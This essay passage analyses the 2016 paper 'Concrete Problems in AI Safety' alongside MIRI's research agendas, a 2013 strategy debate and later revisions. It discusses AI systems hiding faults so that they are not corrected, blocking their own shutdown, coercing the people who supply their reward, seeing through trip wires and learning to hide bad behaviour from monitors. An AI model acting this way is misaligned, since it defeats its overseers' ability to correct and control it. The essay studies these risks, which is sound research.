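In their conclusion, Amodei and colleagues at least recognise that some safety work does not last. They note that engineers had handled many safety problems with ad hoc fixes or case-by-case rules, but think increasingly autonomous systems will need a unified approach that stays relevant as the systems become more powerful. They do not explain how to tell in advance which remedies will stay relevant.

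Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the agenda that MIRI announced that July, offered a criterion. A solution must work on systems much more capable than today's, so a solution that depends on the system not knowing a discoverable fact, or not thinking of a particular strategy, is unsatisfactory in the long term. Several of the 2016 paper's remedies for reward hacking do badly by this standard:

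- Adversarial blinding trains an agent so that it cannot understand some part of its environment, such as how its reward is produced. It depends on ignorance by design.
- Trip wires work only if the agent does not recognise them.
- An adversarial reward function is a second agent that looks for cases where the first has earned reward it did not deserve. Amodei and colleagues say that the checking agent would have to be the more powerful of the two, "in a somewhat subtle sense", so the remedy lasts only as long as engineers can keep the checker ahead.
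- A cap on reward does not depend on ignorance, but it only removes the incentive for extreme strategies. A robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt can still earn the capped reward.

The paper fairly describes all four ideas as preliminary ones that "might be scaled up or combined". It does not separate those that a smarter agent would defeat from those that might still work, although it does warn that a capable enough agent could see through trip wires and avoid them.

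The survey of related work also contains an example of safety research that did not carry over easily. Engineers had formally verified the federal aircraft collision avoidance system, meaning they had proved mathematically that it behaves as it should. Amodei and colleagues call this impressive and successful, but note that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. The goal of safe behaviour still applied to the new methods, but a proven technique for reaching it often did not. Amodei and colleagues do not discuss what this implies for their own techniques.

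### Warnings

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" never states the early-warning claim, but its emphasis on experiments implies it. Amodei and colleagues want experiments that "induce" reward hacking and test solutions to it, which makes sense only if weak agents can show the failure in a harmless form. Olah came closer to stating the claim in his announcement, when he described the problems as minor today and important later.

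Researchers who put a delusion box in front of a weak agent cause the failure themselves, and they can learn from it even if no such failure ever happens by accident. The paper's research programme therefore needs only the modest claim that researchers can deliberately produce mild forms of dangerous failures, whereas a developer who waits for problems to appear in use and then fixes them needs the full early-warning claim.

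Three passages about reward hacking count against the full version. According to one, engineers could correct hacks by iteration, without much harm, in the "relatively simple systems" of the day, but the problem may become more severe. If iteration is safe because the systems are simple, engineers cannot assume that it will stay safe. According to another, an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously, so the dangerous kind of hacking might first appear in systems that are already sophisticated.

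The trip wire passage is the most damaging, because the trip wire is the only remedy on the list meant mainly to give warning, and by the paper's own account a sufficiently capable agent could see through it.

The full version of the assumption is easier to believe for other problems. Side effects such as broken vases and scratched walls are usually easy to see, and the agent has no reason to hide them unless its reward depends on what people see. The paper doesn't treat early warning as a separate question in either case.

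### What the paper leaves out

Amodei and colleagues do not discuss takeoff speed. They mention recent "rapid progress" and expect capabilities to advance, but do not estimate when human-level AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve after that, or whether it might improve in a sudden jump. They use "longer timescales" to mean the periods over which an agent acts. They mention superintelligence only as something other people worry about.

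The omission matters because a sudden jump in capabilities already played a role in the debate the paper was joining. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies such a jump as a crucial assumption of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it supports the conclusion that people cannot solve the problem by trial and error. Researchers who hope to learn from failures need there to be no jump, or need the lessons to come before it. Adamczewski also found that later arguments for AI risk without a jump were generally less detailed, so the 2016 paper was not unusual in leaving its assumption of continuity unexamined.

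Shah and colleagues again state the assumption openly. They rely on "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. The assumption allows sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. As evidence they cite a search of the history of technology that found large jumps were rare, and the tendency of broad benchmark scores to rise without sudden leaps as developers scale up models. They make no assumption about how fast progress will be in calendar time, because AI that does research could speed it up. The assumption covers only capabilities, so a system's ability to deceive its overseers could improve smoothly while they see nothing wrong until it succeeds.

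A second omission is the system that behaves well only while it is weak. Several passages come close. The cleaning robot in the overview might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new messes. Elsewhere, an agent has an incentive to coerce the person who supplies its reward, and stopping an agent from blocking its own shutdown is described as "an interesting problem in its own right." The trip wire passage describes an agent that avoids detection on purpose, but that agent is already doing harm, only less obviously. Amodei and colleagues do not consider an agent that does no harm during testing because it expects people to correct it if it does.

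Taylor and colleagues explain in a few lines that a system has an incentive to conceal a fault in its objective if it knows programmers would repair it, because its current objective is less likely to be achieved after the change. They cite Bostrom's book and a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists both works in its bibliography, so the idea was available when it was written.

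Finally, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" omits unintended goals that a system learns in training, which have no obvious place among the paper's three kinds of accident. The classification assumes that a system with the right objective and accurate beliefs will do what its designer wants.

Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in the bin, and it trains in offices where the bin is always beside the door. It would earn the same reward whether it learned to take rubbish to the bin or to the door. If it learned to take rubbish to the door, then in an office with the bin at the far end it would efficiently pile rubbish by the door, even though it could see the bin. Its designer chose the right objective, and the robot is not mistaken about anything in the room. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system appears to pursue a different goal when its circumstances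 change, either because its goal changes too or because its designers were wrong about the goal all along.

The paper's section on distributional shift covers the example in a broad sense, since the new office differs from the training offices and a robot that noticed the difference could ask for help. But that section is about systems that misperceive or misunderstand their situation. The paper comes closest to describing a competent system with the wrong goal in its footnote about sub-agents that do not serve the top-level agent, but those sub-agents follow rewards that another agent chose for them.

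### A bet on several futures

The best defence of the paper is that it needs no forecast. Amodei and colleagues admit that the risk of larger accidents is hard to gauge, and they call a forward-looking approach "worthwhile and prudent", which is how people justify a precaution. "Robustly useful" can be read the same way. If the work would help in many possible futures, they don't have to know which one is coming.

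Some of the work would also be useful without continuity. Amodei and colleagues expect learning from rare rewards to help RL regardless of its relevance to safety. They see obvious value in a speech recogniser that knows when it is uncertain, and they think a principled approach to safe exploration would simplify even the design of a robot helicopter.

The difference between a bet and a forecast is clearest with numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose the same-methods claim has a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, the same-problems claim has an 80% chance, and if both are true, the transferable-work claim has a 50% chance. The chance that all three are true is

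$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.28$$

Each of the first three claims is at least 50% likely to be true, but they are probably not all true. If the fourth claim, about early warning, has a 50% chance given the other three, the chance that all four are true falls to 14%. Small disagreements about the first three claims can also change the result considerably. The chance that all three are true rises to 43% if each estimate is 0.1 higher and falls to 17% if each is 0.1 lower.

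The 28% estimate is slightly too low, because lessons from the work could also carry over to systems built by new methods. If the problems had a 40% chance of recurring in those systems and the remedies had a 20% chance of working there, this would add 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 2 percentage points.

A project can be an excellent bet even if the forecast behind it has only a 28% chance of being right. Suppose it costs 10 units, yields 5 units through better present-day systems whatever happens, and yields another 100 if the three claims hold. Its expected return is 5 + 28 = 33 units, and it would break even if the chance were only 5%. Doubts about each of the claims therefore do not show that the work was a mistake. The home-insurance comparison in the 2015 open letter's research article relies on the same reasoning.

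The defence shows that a project is worth doing, but not that it is worth more than the alternatives. A theoretical project with the same cost, no short-term benefit, and a 10% chance of yielding 400 units would have an expected return of 40 units. If a whole field chose projects that depended on the same three claims, they would all fail together if those claims were false. MIRI's researchers treated their own work on machine learning as a bet and stated its condition. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of the EA Global talk, introduces its safety question with the words "If so". MIRI planned to spend about half its time on that agenda and half on agent foundations.

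The bet is also less attractive if the work could do harm. Shah and colleagues warn that training a system against a monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. If a remedy like that caused 40 units of damage unless all three claims held, for instance by giving engineers false confidence, the expected return in the example would drop from 33 units to about 4, which is less than the project's cost.

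Finally, the defence covers the claim about transferable work, which Amodei and colleagues hedge and present as a reason to do the research, but not their forecast that the five problems will become "increasingly important" as AI advances. That forecast depends on the arguments they gave for each problem.

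## What did its authors say about the link elsewhere?

Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the paper's authors, argued about the link between weak and strong systems in October 2013, almost three years before the paper was published. They were meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI to discuss whether MIRI's strategy made sense. Holden Karnofsky, who later recommended the 2016 paper on behalf of Open Philanthropy, called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that the strategy did not make sense. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Paul Christiano, a third author, was absent, but he was then writing up mathematics from a MIRI workshop.

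### Context change

The meeting began with the question of when designers have to start thinking about safety. Yudkowsky thought they had to do it from the start, because he knew of no technique for making a powerful system safe after somebody had built it out of whatever worked. Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from a system designed for safety. MIRI's side therefore came close to granting the same-methods claim, though Muehlhauser saw it as bad news.

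Steinhardt preferred a sliding scale, on which people who have done more safety research can add safety later in a system's construction. Amodei asked whether a safe AI could contain a vision system as good as the human visual cortex, if Google built one from neural networks whose inner workings nobody could follow. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, provided that the component only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was more nervous about components that choose actions, and most nervous about those that change the system itself. Nearly all the machine learning of 2013 seemed fine to him at its "present level of power", but the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon would worry him much more.

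Steinhardt thought a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked the last 10,000 times would not work very well, so nobody would get far enough with it to be in danger. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was the change of context. A designer who tries something 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world is not making, in his words, "an independent draw from the same relevant distribution".

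Some statistics show what he was and was not denying. Let a system fail with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. It then gets through 10,000 trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^{10000}$. The highest failure rate compatible with such a record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10000} = 0.03\%$$

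If the true rate were any higher, a perfect record would occur less than one time in twenty. Yudkowsky accepted reasoning of this kind. He said that after 1,000 successful draws from a barrel, he would put the chance of the next one failing below 1 in 1,000. That figure is an average over the possible failure rates, not an upper limit. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely should expect the next draw to fail with probability 1/1,002, while the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 successes is about 0.3%.

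Both calculations require the next case to come out of the same barrel. Suppose that one case in ten in real use is of a kind that the tests never included. Nothing in the test record limits the failure rate on those cases, so the overall rate could be as high as

$$0.9 \times 0.03\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 10\%$$

Another million tests of the old kind would barely lower this figure. Importance weighting cannot help either, for the same reason it could not help a speech recogniser trained without noisy recordings.

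Yudkowsky also had a worry that would remain even without a change of context. He expected a powerful AI to modify itself, and he thought any modification could fail critically. Suppose each one independently had a 0.03% chance of corrupting the system's aims. The chance that 10,000 modifications would all go well is 0.9997 to the power 10,000, or about 5%. He therefore wanted something like mathematical proof at the core of self-modification, to avoid a new risk of error each time, and was content with probabilistic reasoning elsewhere. Steinhardt, by contrast, thought the complexity of general AI was a reason to move away from formal guarantees and towards statistics.

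To illustrate a change of context, Yudkowsky described an AI that makes its user happy while that is its only way to produce smiles. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers its surroundings with smiley faces, and nobody is happier. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said its model of the world was brittle. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well. He said the programmers had misunderstood, because they never knew its goal and had only a record of 10,000 good results.

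That AI has the same fault as the robot that learned to carry rubbish to the door instead of the bin. Amodei and Steinhardt had heard a clear description of such a failure in 2013, so they already knew of it when they left it out of the 2016 paper. They may have left it out because they had not found it believable, or because nobody could easily have run an experiment on it in 2016.

### Fundamentally different problems?

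Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time. A web address that a system relies on may change from one day to the next, and a system that cannot cope with such changes will fail long before it becomes superintelligent. He agreed that much more would change at that point, but argued that any architecture that got that far would already have to be robust.

Yudkowsky expected different things to change between the subhuman and the superintelligent stage. Steinhardt asked, "But why do you think these are fundamentally different problems?" Yudkowsky conceded that they were similar at a sufficiently fundamental level, and said this was why there was any hope at all.

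The extent of the concession depends on how abstractly the problems are described. In the abstract, a system that trusts an outdated web address and a system that makes smiley faces have the same problem, since each goes on doing what used to work. But an engineer could fix the first by having it check the address, which would do nothing for the second. So the claim that the problems are the same can be true in the abstract, while the claim that work on one transfers to the other is false for any particular remedy. Yudkowsky seems to have thought so, since he told Steinhardt that he could break any architecture Steinhardt specified.

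He then rejected the early-warning claim almost explicitly. He said he would be much more optimistic about how civilization would handle AI disasters if he expected them to increase gradually in size, in a way "that people could plot on neat charts". He did not, because he thought the worst problems would arise only after an AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. On this point the disagreement did concern takeoff. Steinhardt's argument that fragile systems fail early works only if the changes at lower levels of capability resemble the changes at the highest levels.

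The two also disagreed about whether ordinary commercial work would teach people how to give machines the right goals. Steinhardt thought it would, at least in part, because companies would want AI to do things that are hard to specify by hand. He mentioned research in which a system watches an expert drive and infers what the driver values. Yudkowsky pointed out that the researchers had already sorted the road into categories, such as bumpy or slippery. He said he would be very impressed by a system that formed the concept of slipperiness on its own. He expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump.

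Steinhardt believed that people had plenty of incentive to work out, before AI became superhuman, how a system should arrive at its goals. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky said, "I believe that's still going to be true in 30 years." Within three years, Steinhardt and his co-authors asked machine-learning researchers in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to work on one part of the problem, scalable oversight.

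### Failing harmlessly first

Amodei suggested that there might be a natural filter. An AI trained in a virtual world or a game might carry over unnoticed mistaken assumptions and so misunderstand the rest of the world. Perhaps a large share of the AIs that could end the world would make such a mistake before they became a threat. "There may be some correlation," he said, between an AI being safe and actually working.

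Yudkowsky agreed that such a filter existed and said it had been operating for sixty years, during which people had built many AIs too weak to destroy anything. But he thought that although an AI has to work to be safe, which for him meant reliably doing good, it can work without being safe.

To illustrate the reply with invented numbers, suppose that engineers try 100 designs, that 60 misunderstand the world and fail harmlessly, and that 10 of the 40 that work are safe. Safety and working are correlated, since a quarter of the working designs are safe and none of the broken ones are. The failures also filter out 60 designs that might otherwise have been dangerous. But 30 of the 40 remaining designs are dangerous, and the harmless failures taught the engineers about mistaken beliefs, which are not what is wrong with those 30.

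Yudkowsky treated beliefs and goals differently because "reality bites back" against a false belief. An AI that thinks things fall upward will make bad predictions, and its healthy parts can notice. But if somebody alters a tenth of its goals, the other nine tenths cannot tell that anything is wrong, because no observation contradicts a goal. Steinhardt argued instead that if designers give the system a sound rule for learning its goals, learning them is on the same level as learning everything else, and a fault that affected one would be likely to affect the other. The early-warning claim depends on this disagreement. If Steinhardt is right, an AI with corrupted goals should usually be visibly bad at other things as well.

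Yudkowsky himself gave an example of a mild early failure. When Nick Bostrom consulted him for a chapter on machine ethics, he had to stretch to find a problem that might affect the systems of the day. He came up with a bank's neural network that judges loan applications and rejects people with typically Black names, although the bank has forbidden it to look at race. By his account, something very close to this then happened, although he was vague about the details. He had not expected to be right and considered the case "extremely crude and basic". Even so, he foresaw the failure by thinking about opaque systems in general, and it occurred in a form people could learn from.

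Karnofsky made the broadest case for waiting and testing. He expected many opportunities for "testing and discovery" before anyone had to give a powerful AI a goal and let it run. He thought people would eventually have to solve the hard philosophical problems, but that they should do so in "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI" rather than through pure theory. Yudkowsky compared this approach to whack-a-mole. He argued that a powerful system will find certain things useful whatever its goal, such as manipulating its overseers, and that a designer who blocks one of these will meet a hundred others. Muehlhauser added that a superintelligence could work out which constraints people were likely to invent and plan around them. Amodei and his co-authors later raised the same objection to their own trip wires.

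Amodei thought that transparency, meaning people's ability to see what a system is doing internally, was "the linchpin point" of the debate. He saw two disagreements, about how hard transparency is and about how much effort developers would put into it. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason, but he thought the group disagreed about more than that. He thought the field had always looked for algorithms that performed well and tried to understand them afterwards. Steinhardt thought performance and understanding went together, since nobody can get a system to work without debugging it. Surprisingly, then, transparency is not among the five problems in the 2016 paper, even though Chris Olah, who led the work on it with Amodei, was already known for visualizing neural networks.

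### The announcements and the interview

The two announcements of the paper differed in how near-term they made its problems sound. Olah, writing for Google, called all five "forward thinking, long-term research questions". Christiano and Greg Brockman, writing for OpenAI a day earlier, called them "very practical" and noted that some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for training RL agents. Both descriptions fit the agenda of Amodei and colleagues, and each company chose the one that suited its readers. Google was responding to public worries that it considered "hypothetical and speculative", and OpenAI to sceptical researchers.

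Amodei made the link much more explicit in an interview that Conn published at the end of August 2016. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked him how people had reacted to the paper. Amodei said that those who worried about long-term risk had liked it, and that "conceptually" many of their scenarios were instances of the problems the paper describes. He named side effects and reward hacking, then extended the point to all five problems. He said that a system "even more powerful than humans" with those problems would lead to the kind of scenario that Bostrom describes.

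Amodei's version of the same-problems claim is stronger than the paper's. "Concrete Problems" had said that the five problems would become more important, and Amodei now said that they were what the long-term thinkers had been talking about all along. The claim is plausible for an AI that takes people's resources because its objective leaves people out, which is a side effect on a very large scale. It is harder to apply to Bostrom's case of a machine that behaves well while it is weak because it expects that its operators would otherwise correct it. One could call that reward hacking, since the machine's good behaviour earns approval under false pretences, but calling it that does not show researchers how to study it in a system that cannot yet form such a plan.

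Amodei was more careful about claiming that current work would transfer to later problems. He hoped that today's problems would "start to shed light" on later ones, and said that work on reward hacking and side effects would be very relevant to the extreme scenarios if researchers did it "in the right way", which he didn't explain. He also said he was glad somebody was thinking about the extreme scenarios, which might become very relevant one day, and that machine-learning researchers should "for now" stick to the kinds of system people had already built.

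He described his difference with long-term thinkers as "more tactical". He valued the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, finds that the system has one part of the problem and not another, and tries again. He said science in general had benefited a lot from this loop.

The 2013 disagreement was more than "tactical." Yudkowsky had argued that testing a system reveals little about how it will behave once its context changes, and that there might be no second attempt after the most important change. If he was right, the feedback loop ends where people need it most. If Amodei was right that powerful systems have the same problems as weak ones, people can complete most of the loop before that change. Neither Amodei nor Baum raised this question in the interview.

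### Christiano's condition

In November 2016, five months after the paper, Christiano set out the argument about methods that the paper lacks. He considered that developers might build AI able to replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, which he called "prosaic" AI. He expected such a system to learn most likely by RL, since other known methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance.

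He did not predict that this would happen, but he thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%. No convincing argument ruled it out, and thirty years of experience had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power could do surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of thought. He also believed that any other kind of advanced AI would probably use many of the same techniques, so part of the work would carry over. Finally, he thought that if powerful AI arrived within about 15 years, it was more likely to be prosaic, and an hour of research would be worth perhaps ten times as much as if it came later.

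These additional reasons matter because, if the same-methods claim has a 10% chance of being true, the bet on continuity in the earlier example would succeed only 4% of the time, just below the 5% that project needed to break even. At the bottom of his range, Christiano's case therefore depends on the work also being useful for other kinds of AI, or on early arrival making it more valuable.

Christiano put an upper limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting until they knew what powerful AI would look like. Suppose the right safety technique depends on some unknown detail of the design, and the most likely possibility has a 25% chance. Researchers who work only on that possibility have a one-in-four chance of doing useful work, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most four times as productive. In general, the gain is at most 1 divided by the probability of the most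 likely design. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were major architectural choices, of which there are few.

His view of experiments was less favourable than the one in the paper. He thought the approaches to aligning AI with human wishes that he found most appealing were so far from working code that researchers would need some good ideas before they even knew which experiments to run. He didn't expect the process of building prosaic AI to supply those ideas. He thought that having the finished system to study might let people work several times faster, but would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing what to do. The paper's five problems were chosen because they were ready for experiments, which excluded the kind of work he was describing.

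Christiano also gave an example that counts against early warning. He imagined an automated organization trained with RL to maximize its profits. While it is weak, its shareholders can collect its earnings, and laws and institutions can restrain it as they restrain ordinary companies. The arrangement looks like a success as long as these restraints hold. But as the organization improves, it may become more powerful than its owners and the police, and nobody has a ready method of making it act in their interest. This is Yudkowsky's change of context with a different cause, since the balance of power around the organization changes while its methods of making money stay the same.

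Some MIRI researchers thought nobody could make prosaic AI safe without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that claims of impossibility are very hard to establish, because they cover every solution anyone might ever propose, but that if this one were true, proving it would be extremely important. People would then know they could not catch up on safety after building the AI, and would have to agree to hold back.

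### Revisions after large models

Two of the six authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, published a revised list five years later in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). They and their colleagues offered a "new roadmap" because machine-learning systems were growing quickly, acquiring new capabilities and entering settings where mistakes have serious consequences. They wrote that recent large-scale models had introduced new safety challenges. The most widely discussed of these models were language models, which learn from huge collections of text and which the 2016 paper had hardly considered.

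The new list has four headings: making systems withstand hazards, identifying hazards, steering systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. Distributional shift fits under the first, and reward hacking under the third. But identifying hazards, which Hendrycks and colleagues call monitoring, is now a problem in its own right, whereas in 2016 it was mostly a matter of a system detecting unfamiliar data. The fourth heading covers the conditions in which people use a system, rather than the system itself.

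With this change, people who had helped to make the same-problems claim qualified it. The old problems were still there, which supports the claim as the 2016 paper stated it. But new capabilities had brought new problems within five years, even though developers were still using neural networks, so continuity of methods was not enough to keep the list complete. The 2021 paper again offered problems that were "ready for research", and a list drawn up by that rule has to change whenever researchers get new systems to experiment on.

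In 2022, Steinhardt distinguished two common ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning, which he called the engineering approach and the philosophy approach. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. Philosophers start from very advanced systems and are willing to reason from thought experiments about behavior that no present system is capable of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* closely fits his description of the engineering approach, including its attention to minor problems that are likely to grow. Steinhardt said that he had mostly favored the engineering approach at first.

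He had since come to think that most machine-learning researchers underrated the philosophers. Larger models had repeatedly shown abilities that smaller ones lacked, and he thought this evidence should lead researchers to expect future systems to differ in kind from present ones, and not to assume that the problems visible today were the ones to prepare for. He also thought that the philosophers underrated experimental evidence, and that neither approach was satisfactory by itself. In 2013 he had asked Yudkowsky why the problems of superintelligence should be fundamentally different from those along the way, but by 2022 he was telling engineers to expect that some of them would be.

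## How did MIRI receive the paper in 2016 and 2017?

MIRI's researchers welcomed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", even though Yudkowsky had argued in the 2013 meeting that tests on weak systems reveal little about strong ones. In its next newsletter, MIRI (2016) called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". That summer the White House asked for views on the safety and control of AI, and MIRI recommended the paper in its reply, alongside its own work. MIRI described the paper's problems as applicable to near-future systems and "likely to also be applicable to more advanced systems down the road". It endorsed the same-problems claim about as cautiously as Amodei and colleagues had made it.

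The paper also changed how MIRI spent its time. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the paper's publication led the institute to do less outreach to the wider AI community and to collaborate more closely with researchers it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. In an August strategy update, MIRI (2016) had listed the paper as a sign that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, was becoming mainstream. MIRI's view of its own task did not change. In the August update, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that MIRI worked on the parts of the problem that were least understood and least suited to the incentives of universities and companies, and that almost nobody else would work on them.

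Reactions to the paper from individual MIRI researchers are few and short. Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications, compared the three agendas in the post of 27 July 2016. In an October question session with MIRI (2016), he cited the overlap with "Concrete Problems", for instance on wireheading, as indirect evidence that MIRI was working on the right problems. Yudkowsky's view is recorded only in a sentence he signed with three co-authors. In it, Taylor and colleagues call the paper valuable because they expect alignment to need both theoretical and applied research. No MIRI researcher seems to have published an extended critique of the paper in these two years.

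MIRI wrote more about its disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links to a post on why Christiano and MIRI's researchers were pursuing different directions, and to a follow-up by Jessica Taylor on the reasons for MIRI's theoretical work. Soares had said in the October session that the central disagreement was over how hard it would be to align AI systems without a correct, principled understanding of how they reason.

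### Two places to start

In the July post, Bensinger described agent foundations as starting with the least understood problems and "Concrete Problems" as starting with the most currently applicable ones. Both are ways of choosing among long-term problems, so he was treating the paper's five problems as ones that would still matter for advanced AI.

Starting with the least understood problems makes sense only if people can make progress on them without a system to test, and if the results will still apply once one exists. MIRI wanted to start there because it expected these problems to need the most work and thought they were the most likely to change how researchers understood everything else. The second reason is strongest if the current picture of the risk is badly wrong somewhere, because correcting it early would prevent years of work based on the mistake.

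The rule of starting with the problems most applicable today assumes that a failure in a current system is an early case of a long-term problem and does not merely resemble one. Bensinger's stated reason for the rule was that these problems connect easily to existing research, but that connection helps with advanced AI only if the lessons carry over. The rule therefore depends on the claim that the work will transfer, in a way that MIRI's rule does not. MIRI's rule has a different weakness, since a theory developed without systems to test it on may not describe any system that people build.

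Soares and Fallenstein had given further criteria in 2014 that explain why MIRI could praise the paper without taking up its problems. One was to avoid crowded subjects. They called the mathematical verification of programs "absolutely crucial" but left it off their list because many people were already working on it. By that standard, the more machine-learning researchers the paper attracted, the less reason MIRI had to join them.

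They also looked for research that people cannot safely hand over to AI systems. A capable automated engineer could improve its own vision, and most goals would give it a reason to. But if a system has an incentive to deceive its programmers, nobody can trust it to work out how to remove that incentive. This criterion favours some of the paper's problems over others, since AI systems could more safely take over research on noisy speech than research on oversight.

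### A map of three agendas

Bensinger's post matched the topics of "Concrete Problems" with topics in agent foundations and in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a new agenda that MIRI was announcing. The table rearranges his list.

| "Concrete Problems" | MIRI's machine-learning agenda | Agent foundations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals | Realistic world-models |
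| Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification | Ambiguity identification |
| Negative side effects | Impact measures | Domesticity |
| Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | none |
| Safe exploration | none | none |
| none | Robust human imitation; conservative concepts; mild optimization; averting instrumental incentives | none |
| none | none | Decision theory; logical uncertainty; Vingean reflection |

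Bensinger used an equals sign only between MIRI's own two agendas, which both cover ambiguity identification and impact measures (also called domesticity) under different names. He marked every match with "Concrete Problems" as a similarity, "sometimes very rough".

Three agent-foundations topics have no counterpart in the paper. *Decision theory* concerns what makes an action the best one available. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the program treats its copy's move as fixed, defecting earns more whatever that move is, so both defect and get 1 point each. But the copy always does whatever the program does, so cooperating would have earned 3. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that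 accounts for this logical link, which also matters in a weaker form when other people predict an agent's choices imperfectly.

*Logical uncertainty*, described earlier, arises whenever an agent considers what a plan would lead to or what a piece of software would do.

*Vingean reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. An AI that designs a smarter successor cannot check every decision the successor will make, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It needs general grounds for trusting the successor, which are hard to get in formal logic. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent and sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on proofs in such a system cannot prove that a successor using the same system is sound. This problem is the theoretical form of Yudkowsky's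 worry in 2013 about an AI that modifies itself.

All three topics concern what good reasoning is, and in 2016 they would have been hard to turn into an experiment on a cleaning robot. Their omission from "Concrete Problems" was probably deliberate. Bensinger said in the October session that Open Philanthropy's research advisors did not think any of the three was likely to matter for safety. The four technical advisors it had consulted on its 2016 grant to MIRI were Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt.

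### An agenda with a stated condition

MIRI's machine-learning agenda, by Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, lists eight problems, three of which aim to keep people involved in a system's decisions. *Inductive ambiguity identification* means noticing when the training examples leave an answer open, and asking. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army network that learned to tell Soviet from American tanks using photographs in which every Soviet tank stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud. *Robust human imitation* means copying what a trusted person would do, which gives up some of the benefits of advanced AI in return for milder failures. *Informed oversight* means making a system's work easier to judge. For example, a program can plagiarize a novel more easily than a reader can detect it, so Christiano had suggested also training the program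 to report which works it drew on. Informed oversight also covers systems that deceive their overseers even when checking takes little effort, a possibility that the scalable oversight section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out.

The other five problems concern systems that act with little supervision. *Generalizable environmental goals* are about the world, not the system's sensor readings, so a robot told to provide lunch cannot succeed by fooling its camera. *Conservative concepts* exclude doubtful cases, so a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty should assume the cat is not food. *Impact measures* resemble the paper's penalty for side effects, and *mild optimization* means pursuing a goal without trying too hard to maximize it. *Averting instrumental incentives* means removing a system's reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources, whatever its goal.

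Taylor, who led the project, gave an example of the last two in her 2016 talk. Suppose a robot has a 99.9% chance of making a sandwich, and the remaining risk is that somebody switches it off. If it first prevents people from interfering, its chance rises to 99.9999%. A system that maximizes its chance of success will prevent the interference even though the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it will do so without hacking its reward. A mild optimizer would stop looking for better plans once it had one with a 99.9% chance.

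Taylor and colleagues wanted stronger guarantees than was usual in machine learning, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. One method that offers this is "Knows What It Knows" learning. The learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it asks a person. In the simplest case, there are $|H|$ possible rules, one of them is right, and the person always answers correctly. The learner asks only when at least two rules disagree, so each reply rules out at least one of them, and

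$$\text{questions} \le |H| - 1, \qquad \text{mistakes} = 0$$

A tank classifier with only two rules, one about tank types and one about brightness, would make only one query, the first time it saw an American tank in sunshine. The guarantee does not require new cases to resemble old ones, so it still holds under the change of context that worried Yudkowsky. But it requires the right rule to be among the rules the learner considers, and efficient versions existed only for simple sets of rules. Taylor said in the talk that reality will not be among a learner's hypotheses, since they have to fit inside the learner.

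Her own research at MIRI tried a weaker assumption. Let $Q$ be the system's beliefs and $P$ the unknown correct ones, and suppose that, for some number $k$, the system never gives an outcome less than $1/k$ of its correct probability. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le k \cdot Q(\text{catastrophe})$$

As an illustration, if $k$ is 100 and the system refuses every action for which it estimates more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the true chance for any action it takes is at most one in 10,000. Taylor reported promising early results in some settings, but the research was unfinished.

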